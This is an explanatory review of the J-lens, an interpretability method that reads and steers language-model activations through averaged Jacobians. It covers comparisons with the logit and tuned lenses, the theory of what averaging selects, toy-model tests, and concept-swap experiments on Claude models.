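The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has one, which is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. The J-lens vector for "dog" is J_ℓᵀu, where u is the unembedding row for "dog". This is the earlier formula for the direction that most raises a token's score, with an averaged Jacobian instead of a single one. Apart from the final normalisation, the lens score for "dog" is the dot product of this vector with the activation.

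A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions (about 256,000 versus 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). The J-lens vectors can therefore span the whole space, in which case any activation can be written as a combination of them in infinitely many ways. To get a meaningful subset, Anthropic's researchers allow only combinations of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The activations that can be written this way make up the J-space. It isn't a linear subspace, because adding two combinations of 25 vectors can give a combination of 50.

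They chose 25 by adding J-lens vectors to an approximation of real activations until the next vector improved the fit by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at about 25 vectors for a typical activation. In roughly the first third of the model, it happened almost immediately. With 25 vectors, the J-lens explained at most 10 per cent of the variance of activations beyond what random vectors explained.

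Most of an activation therefore lies outside the J-space. This figure is weak evidence of how important either part is, because a small component can have a large effect on later layers. It also depends on the vocabulary, since concepts without their own token may count as outside the J-space even if the model uses them the same way it uses concepts that have one.

### Reading, steering and swapping

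Researchers can use J-lens vectors to read an activation or to change it. To read it, they can rank the whole vocabulary, track the score of one token, or find the sparse combination of the vectors that best approximates the activation. The ranking often contains several words for the same thing, because related words have similar vectors. The sparse combination tends to be less repetitive.

To change it, they can steer along a J-lens vector or ablate it, which means removing the activation's component along that vector. A third operation, the coordinate swap, exchanges one concept for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the old and new tokens. The swap is

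c = V⁺h, then h ← h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains two coordinates, and σ exchanges them. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors doesn't change.

A three-dimensional example shows why the pseudoinverse is necessary. Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation be (3.3, 0.4, 5). The first two entries of the activation equal 3 times the spider vector plus 0.5 times the ant vector. The dot products with the activation are 3.3 for "spider" and 2.3 for "ant", which makes "ant" seem strongly present. Most of that 2.3 comes from the overlap between the two word vectors. The pseudoinverse recovers the coordinates 3 and 0.5. Exchanging them gives (2.3, 2.4, 5), which has a dot product of 2.3 with "spider" and 3.3 with "ant".

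Ablation doesn't correct for overlap in this way. Removing the component along "spider" leaves (0, 0.4, 5), which lowers the score for "ant" from 2.3 to 0.32. Ablating one word can therefore suppress related words too, which matters when interpreting the abilities a model loses.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens is a variation on two older methods. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. This approximation is reasonable near the end of a model, where the remaining layers change the residual stream relatively little. The tuned lens instead trains an affine map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's own next-token probabilities.

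Anthropic's researchers compared the three on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step facts, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and spelling mistakes. For each prompt, they recorded whether the expected concept was among the top k tokens at any layer, and averaged the success rate over a range of k values.

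The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step facts and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens did worst overall and found almost nothing on associations and rhyme, where the researchers read the activation just before punctuation or a new line.

One multi-step prompt had "Mars" as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer. In successive layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before about 58 per cent of the way through the model it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" as its top token from 38 per cent onwards, and "Mars" appeared lower in the list, if at all.

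The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. On multi-step prompts, ablating a J-lens vector changed the output probabilities about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vector from either of the other two lenses. Swaps also worked more often with J-lens vectors.

The order was nearly reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. So the J-lens is better for finding concepts that the model hasn't expressed, and the tuned lens is better for estimating how early the model's answer becomes predictable.

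#### A comparison on other models

The entity lens offers an independent test of how much a Jacobian adds to the logit lens. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* applied both lenses to subjects such as people and countries, before any question about them appeared in the text. For each relation, it measured how highly each lens ranked the answer the model later gave. It checked whether these rankings predicted which of 28 relations have faithful linear maps. The table shows the rank correlations for the version of the entity lens that doesn't subtract a baseline.

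| Model | Entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The Jacobian gave much higher correlations than the identity matrix in four of the seven models, nearly the same correlations in Mistral, and lower ones in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. With only 28 relations, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The results still suggest that the Jacobian's advantage varies between models, so Anthropic's comparison on Claude may not hold for every model.

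The readouts also showed that some errors concern the subject rather than the relation. For the star "rho01 Cnc", in the constellation Cancer, the top words included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also short for computerised numerical control.

### Why a regression skips ahead

The usual explanation for why the J-lens differs from the tuned lens is that it uses a derivative to measure causal effects instead of a regression that learns correlations. If texts about Mars often later mention the colour red, a regression can learn to predict "red" from the activation for Mars. A derivative measures the effect of slightly strengthening that activation while holding everything else fixed. This change is too small to trigger new reasoning steps, so the J-lens should show the concept itself rather than what the model will conclude from it.

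A small model shows that this argument is only partly right. Let m be 1 if an activation represents Mars and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if another part of the text asks for a colour. The final score for "Mars" is m, which the residual stream carries through unchanged. Later layers compute the score for "red" as

2 · max(0, m + q − 1.5),

which is 1 if the text involves Mars and asks for a colour, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 per cent of texts involve Mars and half of those ask for a colour.

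In a regression on m alone, "red" rises by 0.5 on average when m goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of "red" with respect to m is 2 in the 0.5 per cent of texts where both conditions hold and zero in the rest, so its average is 0.01. For "Mars", both methods give 1. The value for "Mars" is therefore 100 times that for "red" under the averaged derivative, but only twice as large under the regression.

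On a text that asks for the colour of Mars, however, the derivative is 2 for "red" and 1 for "Mars", so a Jacobian from that text alone would rank the conclusion, "red", above "Mars". Averaging, more than taking the derivative, excludes the later conclusion in this example, because the model draws it on few texts in the corpus. If the model always added half of m to the score for "red", whatever the question, the averaged derivative would be 0.5, the same as the regression. The J-lens should therefore leave out conclusions that depend on an unusual context, but not associations that the model makes almost everywhere.

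The comparison on Claude fits this account, but it isn't a clean test, because the two lenses also differ in which tokens they cover. The tuned lens predicts only the next token, whereas the J-lens counts effects on all later tokens. The regression by Hernandez and colleagues is inconclusive too. It was less faithful than their relational maps when fitted to the same eight examples, but it may have had too little data. Eight pairs of vectors can't determine a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, whereas each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix.

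### Variants of the J-lens

Anthropic's researchers also varied the method to find out which parts matter. One variant includes only the effect on the present position (t′ = t), and another includes only the effect on later positions (t′ > t). A third freezes the attention weights during the backward pass, as the detached Jacobian does. They also tried using medians instead of means and leaving out positions with unusually large activations.

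They describe the results as fairly consistent across these choices. Using the mean and stopping at the second-to-last layer made the lens slightly better at finding intermediate concepts. Fixing the attention weights could increase the effect of ablations, although it removes part of the true derivative. The effect may increase because the derivative of where a head attends varies more from text to text than the derivative of what it carries, and so adds noise to the average. Leaving out the first few tokens of each prompt, or positions just before punctuation, made no meaningful difference. Using more than ten prompts also made little difference.

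An outside reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment concluded from the same tests that most of the measured gain comes from including future tokens, because variants that count only the present position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to correcting for how representations change between layers, but on the reviewer's reading, this correction accounts for the smaller part.

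The tests may understate the value of that correction because they count a lens as successful if the concept appears at any layer. Many concepts are still present in the later layers, where the logit lens works well, so also finding them earlier doesn't raise a lens's score. The researchers say that even the present-only version gives more readable results than the logit lens in earlier layers, but this is an impression from examples.

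The present-only variant is also a fairer comparison with the tuned lens, because both concern the same position. If it does slightly better than the logit lens, and the logit lens does better than the tuned lens, then future tokens can't fully explain why the J-lens finds intermediate concepts that the tuned lens misses. That supports the argument about regression, although the two methods still differ in other ways, such as the constant that the tuned lens adds.

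### Limits of the method

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it can identify only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. In a model that splits numbers into digits, twenty-two has no vector of its own. Some abstract concepts may be spread over many words and never reach the top of the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to build vectors for longer phrases, and the researchers think they can improve this method.

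The lens also works in only some layers. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise, and the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the residual stream. The researchers can't tell whether early layers contain little that the model could put into words or the averaged Jacobian fails to capture what is there. Sampling error, which was larger in the early layers of GPT-2 medium, could contribute to the noise. More prompts would reduce that error, but not the error from replacing dozens of nonlinear layers with one matrix.

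The tuned lens doesn't solve this problem. In the same early layers, its matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the next token comes from the constant it adds. That constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the text.

In about the last 8 per cent of the model's layers, the J-lens matrix approaches the identity and all three lenses mostly show the next token. In the counting example, words about introspection stayed near the top until the last few layers, where the predicted token replaced them. The researchers used statistics of the readouts to locate this boundary, and they have no independent definition of where intermediate concepts end and preparation for output begins.

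Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to a human reader, and nobody has measured how often this happens on Claude. A list also doesn't show how its words relate. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model has probably represented all three, but we can't tell from the list whether the model has connected the number to the spider.

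## What averaging selects, from analysis and toy models

The average of several matrices need not resemble any of them. Suppose a model's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) in one text, and rows (1, 0) and (0, −3) in another. In both texts, the second axis is the most sensitive direction, with a singular value of 3. The average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the second axis has no effect, and the top singular vector is the first axis, which ranked second in both texts. Averaging can also hide differences in sensitivity between directions. If one Jacobian has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1) and another has rows (1, 0) and (0, 9), each stretches one axis nine times as much as the other, but their average stretches every direction by a factor of 5.

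Averaging causes fewer problems for the directions that belong to words, because their formula, Jᵀu for a word with unembedding row u, is linear in J. Averaging the vectors from many texts therefore gives the same result as applying the formula to the averaged Jacobian. As Murphy and Brostow show, this makes a J-lens vector exactly the direction that, to first order, raises its word's score fastest on average across contexts. In a particular text, moving along that direction may still leave the score unchanged or lower it. If the second output in the first example is the score for "dog", the two texts give the directions (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the J-lens vector for "dog", their average, is zero.

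Averaging JᵀJ keeps opposite effects from cancelling, because it records the squared size of the response and ignores its sign. *JLD* (2026) does this to measure how different two images look. In the example, the average of JᵀJ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 9), so the second axis still ranks first. Ignoring the sign suits a measure of visual difference, where only the size of a change matters, but finding which word a direction promotes requires the sign.

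### Individual and averaged Jacobians in four open models

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues looked for this mismatch in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They computed 768 Jacobians per model, eight for each of 96 prompts, and plotted the singular values and singular vectors in two dimensions. In all four models, the plots showed the averaged Jacobian separated from the individual ones.

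The average would have a different spectrum from any individual Jacobian even if every Jacobian were the same matrix plus independent noise, because averaging 768 of them would remove most of the noise. It would still capture what they share. These Jacobians were also taken from one position to the next, so they lacked the identity matrix that the residual stream contributes when the source and target positions are the same. Jacobians from a position to itself would presumably agree better.

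For the J-lens, at least, the average converges quickly, and ten prompts are nearly enough. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the outside review that Anthropic invited, reports respectable results from even a single prompt. But one prompt contains thousands of pairs of positions, so this doesn't show that one pair would be enough.

### Three factors

Ostrow and colleagues then worked out which directions survive. Take a direction v of length 1 at some layer, and let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from one position to the final layer τ tokens later. The context c stands for both the text and the position in it. Averaging K over the lags τ from 1 to H gives G(c), and averaging G(c) over contexts gives J. (Anthropic's version also includes τ = 0.) Writing E for an average, they define

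a = E‖K v‖, ρ_τ = E‖G v‖ / E‖K v‖, ρ_c = ‖J v‖ / E‖G v‖.

The magnitude, a, is the average size of the response to a small push along v. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is close to 1 if the push has much the same effect on the final activations at all later tokens, and close to 0 if the effects at different tokens cancel. The context coherence, ρ_c, does the same for different contexts. Neither can exceed 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than their average length. When we multiply the three factors, the denominators cancel:

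‖J v‖ = a ρ_τ ρ_c.

The top right singular vector of J is the unit vector v that makes the product Jv longest. Each later right singular vector does the same among unit vectors perpendicular to those before it.

For example, suppose the response always lies along one output direction. At two successive tokens it is 3 and 1 in one context, and −3 and 1 in another. The average size is 2. Averaging over lags gives 2 in the first context and −1 in the second. These have an average size of 1.5, so the lag coherence is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The average over both lags and contexts is 0.5, so the context coherence is 0.5/1.5 = ⅓. The product 2 × 0.75 × ⅓ equals the size of this overall average, 0.5.

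This identity holds for any collection of matrices, so no experiment on a language model could contradict it. It helps separate the reasons a direction might rank low. In the first example, the second axis has a magnitude of 3 but a context coherence of 0.

The name "context coherence" can mislead, though, because a direction can score highly while having no effect in most contexts. Suppose a direction has the same response of 100 in 1 per cent of contexts and no response in the rest. Its context coherence is 1, the highest possible, and it ranks level with a direction that has a response of 1 everywhere. In the earlier model of Mars and the colour red, the effect on "red" was also the same wherever it occurred, so its context coherence was 1. The effect came out small only because it occurred in so few texts.

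A trained model needn't have directions that work the same way across texts, but *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a possible reason why it would. Many parts of a model write a concept such as basketball into the residual stream, and many others read it, so they have to use a common direction. Over many training updates, pushes towards directions specific to one prompt would tend to cancel, while pushes towards a common direction would add up. This first-principles argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

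### Growth across layers

Ostrow and colleagues connect the magnitude to Lyapunov exponents, which physicists use to describe chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow roughly exponentially, and the exponent is their rate of growth:

χ = (1/T) log(final size / initial size),

where T is the number of steps. A disturbance that grows by 5 per cent per layer is 2.18 times as large after 16 layers, and its exponent is about 0.049.

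The classical Lyapunov exponent is a limit as time T goes to infinity. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a language model has between 6 and about 100 layers, so only finite-time exponents make sense for it. Each of these is the logarithm of a singular value of the Jacobian, divided by the number of layers. In the J-lens analysis, depth corresponds to time and token position to space. The leading directions are those along which a disturbance grows, or at least survives, through the layers while affecting later tokens evenly.

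Finite-time exponents depend on the input. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed the largest exponent for every image in a set of handwritten digits, using a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units. It was small or negative for images in the middle of each digit's cluster, and large near the boundaries between digits, where the network also made more mistakes. Along a path that gradually changed a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and then fell. If language models behave similarly, some of their strongest responses occur near a boundary and along a direction specific to it, so they could contribute little to an average over many texts.

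The exponents of separate layers also can't simply be added. Suppose two layers each double one direction and leave the others unchanged. If both double the same direction, together they stretch it by a factor of 4, but if the two directions are perpendicular, nothing grows by more than a factor of 2. In the Pythia models, Farid found that training makes each layer stretch disturbances more, but reduces the alignment between the directions that consecutive layers stretch.

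### Variance and word directions

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. A push along the first axis always has the same effect, while the effect of a push along the second changes sign between contexts and from token to token, so the averaged Jacobian responds only to the first. If the activations have variance β along the first axis and 1 along the second, the selected direction accounts for β/(1 + β) of the variance. With the same Jacobians, that share is about 1 per cent when β is 0.01 and 99 per cent when β is 100.

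The paper treats this as consistent with the J-space's small share of activation variance on Claude, but a share of 90 per cent would have been equally consistent with it.

The J-space consists of combinations of word directions, which generally differ from the singular vectors. If J has singular values σᵢ, with output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ, the J-lens vector for a word with unembedding row w is

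Jᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ.

Each word's J-lens vector is a mixture of J's input singular directions, each weighted by its singular value and by how well the corresponding output direction aligns with the word's unembedding row. Suppose J has singular values of 4 and 1, and two words have unembedding rows of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) along the output directions. The rows are perpendicular, but the J-lens vectors are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.88. A few dominant singular values can therefore make the vectors for unrelated words similar, so ablating one word's vector may also affect unrelated words.

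### A test with known hidden states

To test the analysis on a trained network, Ostrow and colleagues needed data with hidden variables they could control. They used a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random and produces visible tokens. The model had three independent states, each a position on a ring of eight places. At each step, a state either moves a fixed number of places, give or take one, or jumps to a random place. The probability that it moves rather than jumps is called its persistence. About a fifth of the tokens reveal all three positions and the rest are blank, so the network has to carry forward the last positions shown to predict the next token.

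The best possible predictor is a Bayes filter, which computes the exact probability of every state. The researchers derived its averaged Jacobian by hand. Let α be the fraction of a belief's strength that survives a blank token, r that fraction times the probability of a blank, and θ the angle a state turns per step. Up to a common factor, the singular value for the state is

σ = αr / |1 − r e^{iθ}|.

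Higher persistence raises α and r, which raises σ. Turning lowers σ because the effects at successive tokens point in different directions and partly cancel.

They also trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on the same data, with eight runs per setting. For the transformers, the theory predicted only the order of the singular vectors, because transformers output log-probabilities, which change the scale. They identified the singular vectors by measuring their overlap with the directions that represented each state in the transformer's activations.

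| What varied | Predicted factor | Order in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 | Magnitude of 0.82, 1.23 or 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Moves of 0, 2 or 4 places per step | Lag coherence of 1, 0.35 or 0.24 | As predicted in every run at the embeddings, and in all but one run after the first layer |
| Mean of a reversing key: 1, 0.75 or 0 | Context coherence of 1, 0.75 or 0 | As predicted, but noisier |

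In the third experiment, each ring had only two places, and a visible key in the preceding token determined whether a token showed a state's true position or the opposite one. A key with a mean of 1 never reversed the position, and a key with a mean of 0 reversed it half the time. In the Bayes filter, the effects of a state reversed half the time cancel exactly, so the state disappears from the averaged Jacobian, even though predicting the tokens depends on it just as it does on the others.

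This is also where the transformers differed most from the theory. Their context coherence was much higher than zero for the half-reversed state and lower than predicted for the other two. The paper suggests that transformers may be biased towards computations that work the same way in every context, but doesn't test this. Several singular vectors also matched other things, such as the key itself or whether the current token was blank.

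The most demanding test measured where two states swap places in the ranking. The paper's formula predicts that a stationary state with a persistence of 0.65 ranks equal to a state with a persistence of 0.95 that makes a quarter turn at every step. The Bayes filter matched these predictions almost perfectly. Across 220 trained transformers, the swap occurred within about 0.07 of the predicted persistence, with errors in opposite directions at the two layers.

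These experiments show that the ranking can follow the three factors when a network stores a few independent variables in separate directions. A large model probably has far more features than dimensions, so its singular vectors may mix features. The experiments varied the magnitude by changing how long information lasted across tokens. The networks had only two layers, so the results are little evidence about growth across dozens of layers. The experiments tested singular vectors rather than lists of words, and the paper doesn't measure the three factors for any direction in a large language model.

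### Lenses for effects that change from token to token

An ordinary average over later tokens keeps the steady part of an effect. If a push changes a score by 3, −3, 3 and −3 at four successive tokens, the average is zero. Ostrow and colleagues propose ω-J-lenses, a family of lenses that multiply the Jacobian at lag τ by e^{−iωτ} before averaging. Setting ω to 0 gives the usual lens. Setting it to π reverses the sign at every other token, so the four effects average to a magnitude of 3. Values in between select effects that repeat over more than two tokens.

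In the experiment with moving states, each value of ω gave the most weight to the states that turned at a matching speed, in both the Bayes filter and a transformer. This was a single run. The researchers suggest that such lenses could pick out grammar, which changes from word to word, but they haven't tried this on a language model. Real grammar doesn't repeat at fixed intervals the way a state on a ring does, so its effects may not be concentrated at any one frequency.

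### The averaged Jacobian as a regression

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a different account. They treat the averaged Jacobian as an approximation to a least-squares regression that predicts y, the average of the final activations at the present and later tokens, from the activation h. The best slope for such a regression is

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

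The link is Stein's lemma, a result from 1981. In one dimension, if y = f(h) and h has density p, integration by parts gives

E[f′(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)],

where s is the derivative of log p. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², s(h) is −(h − μ)/σ². The right-hand side is then Cov(f(h), h)/σ², which is the regression slope. The same holds in many dimensions, so if activations had a Gaussian distribution and y depended only on h, the averaged Jacobian would equal W* exactly, however curved f was.

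Without the Gaussian assumption, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h has mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is 3 whatever the distribution. The regression slope is 3 for a normal distribution, 6 for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and 1 if h is always 1 or −1.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts the factor at 1,000 to 10,000. This rules out an exact equality but doesn't determine the size of the gap. The extreme values tend to occur at a single token position and hardly vary between inputs, so leaving out that position removes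 much of the problem. Yan and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the gap, which is zero for a linear f under any distribution, so heavy tails matter only to the extent that the rest of the model is nonlinear.

Even if activations were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian would generally differ from the slope of a regression on h alone. The final activations also depend on activations at other positions, which are correlated with h because they come from the same text. The Jacobian holds these other activations fixed, while a regression on h alone does not. Suppose y = h + z, where z comes from another position, h and z each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the regression slope is 1.8. When the inputs are jointly Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that the averaged Jacobian equals the slope on h in a regression that includes all of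 them.

The paper's measurements on Qwen3-8B don't settle the matter. Both error terms shrink towards the last layer, which fits the J-lens's poor results in early layers, but almost any linear approximation should improve as fewer layers remain. The measure of total error also adds a squared error in activations to a squared difference between matrices, which have different units. The tuned lens's poor results on intermediate concepts in Claude are some evidence against the regression account, but only indirect evidence, because Yan and colleagues' regression targets an average over later activations instead of the next token.

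The same paper also reports that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Under either account, an average over all pairs therefore depends heavily on this small share of pairs.

### What averaging should miss

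Averaging most clearly misses information whose effect reverses with the context. A direction for "trumpet" should raise "yes" when the question is whether the instrument is made of brass, and lower it when the question is whether it is made of wood. The J-lens may still show "trumpet", but its opposing effects on the answer will largely cancel in the average. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" reverses many effects at once. Averaging separately within groups of similar contexts could preserve some of these effects if the groups happen to separate the opposing cases.

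Information that matters only for the next word or two, such as whether a noun or a verb should come next, is also likely to fade in an average over a hundred later tokens. A concept that only one part of the model uses is likely to fade as well. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that such a concept doesn't need a shared direction. A concept that has an effect only beyond the edge of a plateau may fade too, because its derivative could be close to zero in almost every text.

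## Intervention experiments on Claude models

A word can appear in a J-lens readout without affecting the model's answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether Claude uses the directions that the lens identifies. The experiments change activations along those directions and record how the output changes. The main method is the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two words' J-lens vectors in an activation. Most experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some are repeated on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth and calls the band from about 38 to 92, where readouts make most sense, the workspace.

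### Changing a report and changing an unspoken step

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When they asked for a sport, it said soccer. After they swapped the vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it said rugby. Across the categories, swaps moved the new item into the five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The researchers used only new items that had started outside the top ten.

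This mostly confirms that the method works as designed, since a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that promotes a word. Concepts that Claude uses but never outputs are a harder test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its top answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tried this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The top answer matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

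Swaps also changed Claude's plans. Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night", and the lens showed "fight" before the line began. The line normally ended in "coming fight", but swapping "fight" for "light" made it end in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another task, Claude had previously chosen A and was told that the outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat the choice or switch, replying with one letter. Exchanging the repeat and switch directions between the happy and sad prompts reversed its choice in both.

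#### Does the intermediate step come first?

The swap from "spider" to "ant" could work only because the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", so that swapping the animals also swaps in a little of the new answer. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly should take effect at the same depth. In tests of both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, so Claude seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

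Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related explanation in an outside review written at Anthropic's invitation and included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then add "Frenchness" to "capital city" without first identifying the country. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this explanation unlikely and also rules out a simple overlap between the two vectors.

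He found the rhyme and the choice between repeating and switching even harder to explain away. He also gave weight to an arithmetic example on Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers also patched activations using directions they had obtained without the J-lens, by averaging differences between activations, and found that the same depths mattered for the answer.

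Nanda is less sure about a result on translation. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the readout, and swapping it for "long" changed Claude's answer to the Chinese word for "long". Claude may work out the answer in English first, or the English and Chinese words may have similar vectors, with the English one ranking higher only because its unembedding vector is longer.

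### The part of a concept outside the J-space

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might work just as well. To test this, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into its best approximation using 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients, and the remainder. The approximation, which lies in the J-space, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

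For each concept in the two-hop questions, the researchers averaged activations over several prompts that implied the concept in different ways, without naming it, and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average over all concepts. This time they used 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table compares swaps along each part. The reporting column gives the share of trials in which the new item reached the top five, and the two-hop column gives the share of 90 questions on which the new answer came first.

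| What the researchers swapped | Reporting | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the part outside the J-space acts indirectly. Changing that part at one layer might cause later layers to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values at every position and layer. Most of the remaining effect then disappeared.

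In the reporting test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length. Before scaling, the outside part would have been nearly four times as long as the inside part, so the 59 and 5 per cent compare the effects of equal pushes rather than the effects of the two parts at their natural sizes. In a second experiment, the researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations of the user's message, Claude named lightning as the thought, but didn't say the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, J-lens vectors produced a correct report in most trials, and the inside part of a concept vector did nearly as well. The outside part produced few reports even when the push was several times stronger.

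The controls for two-hop questions are more informative, because Claude never outputs the concept that the researchers change. But the 25 J-lens vectors that best approximate "China" might include one for "Beijing", and holding its coordinate fixed would block the answer as well as the intermediate concept. The fall from 28 to 6 per cent could therefore overstate how much of the effect passes through the intermediate concept.

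### One swap for many questions

If later layers share one direction for France, the same swap should change the answer to any question about France. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the answers for China. They then repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs of items per question and 192 trials in total. The correct answer for the swapped-in item ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

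Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap. A swap only exchanges coordinates, so if the activation contains little "seven", the swap adds little "three". Countries had the strongest presence and swapped most reliably, while number words had the weakest and swapped poorly.

It is unclear why small numbers appear only weakly. Claude may calculate with them outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the vectors for the number words. In the second case, the lens would be using the wrong directions for these concepts, and a failed swap would provide little evidence about how Claude handles numbers.

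### Tasks that a swap doesn't affect

Swaps have no effect on some uses of the same information. The researchers gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question. Claude then named the language as French, gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and translated "hello" as "Bonjour". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted.

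The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence there isn't evidence that the current task depends on it. But the swap covered only the question's tokens, so Claude could have continued in Spanish by attending to the unchanged activations of the passage, including their J-space content.

A test on line lengths avoids this problem because its swap covered every position. To continue text with a fixed line width, Claude has to track how many characters each line contains. While Claude was only continuing the text, number words were almost absent from the readout, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the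 count written as a word, numbers appeared even more often, and the swap changed the answer from F to S. The pattern held across 11 passages. Claude can evidently use a count without representing it along J-lens vectors, and bring it into the J-space when a question requires it.

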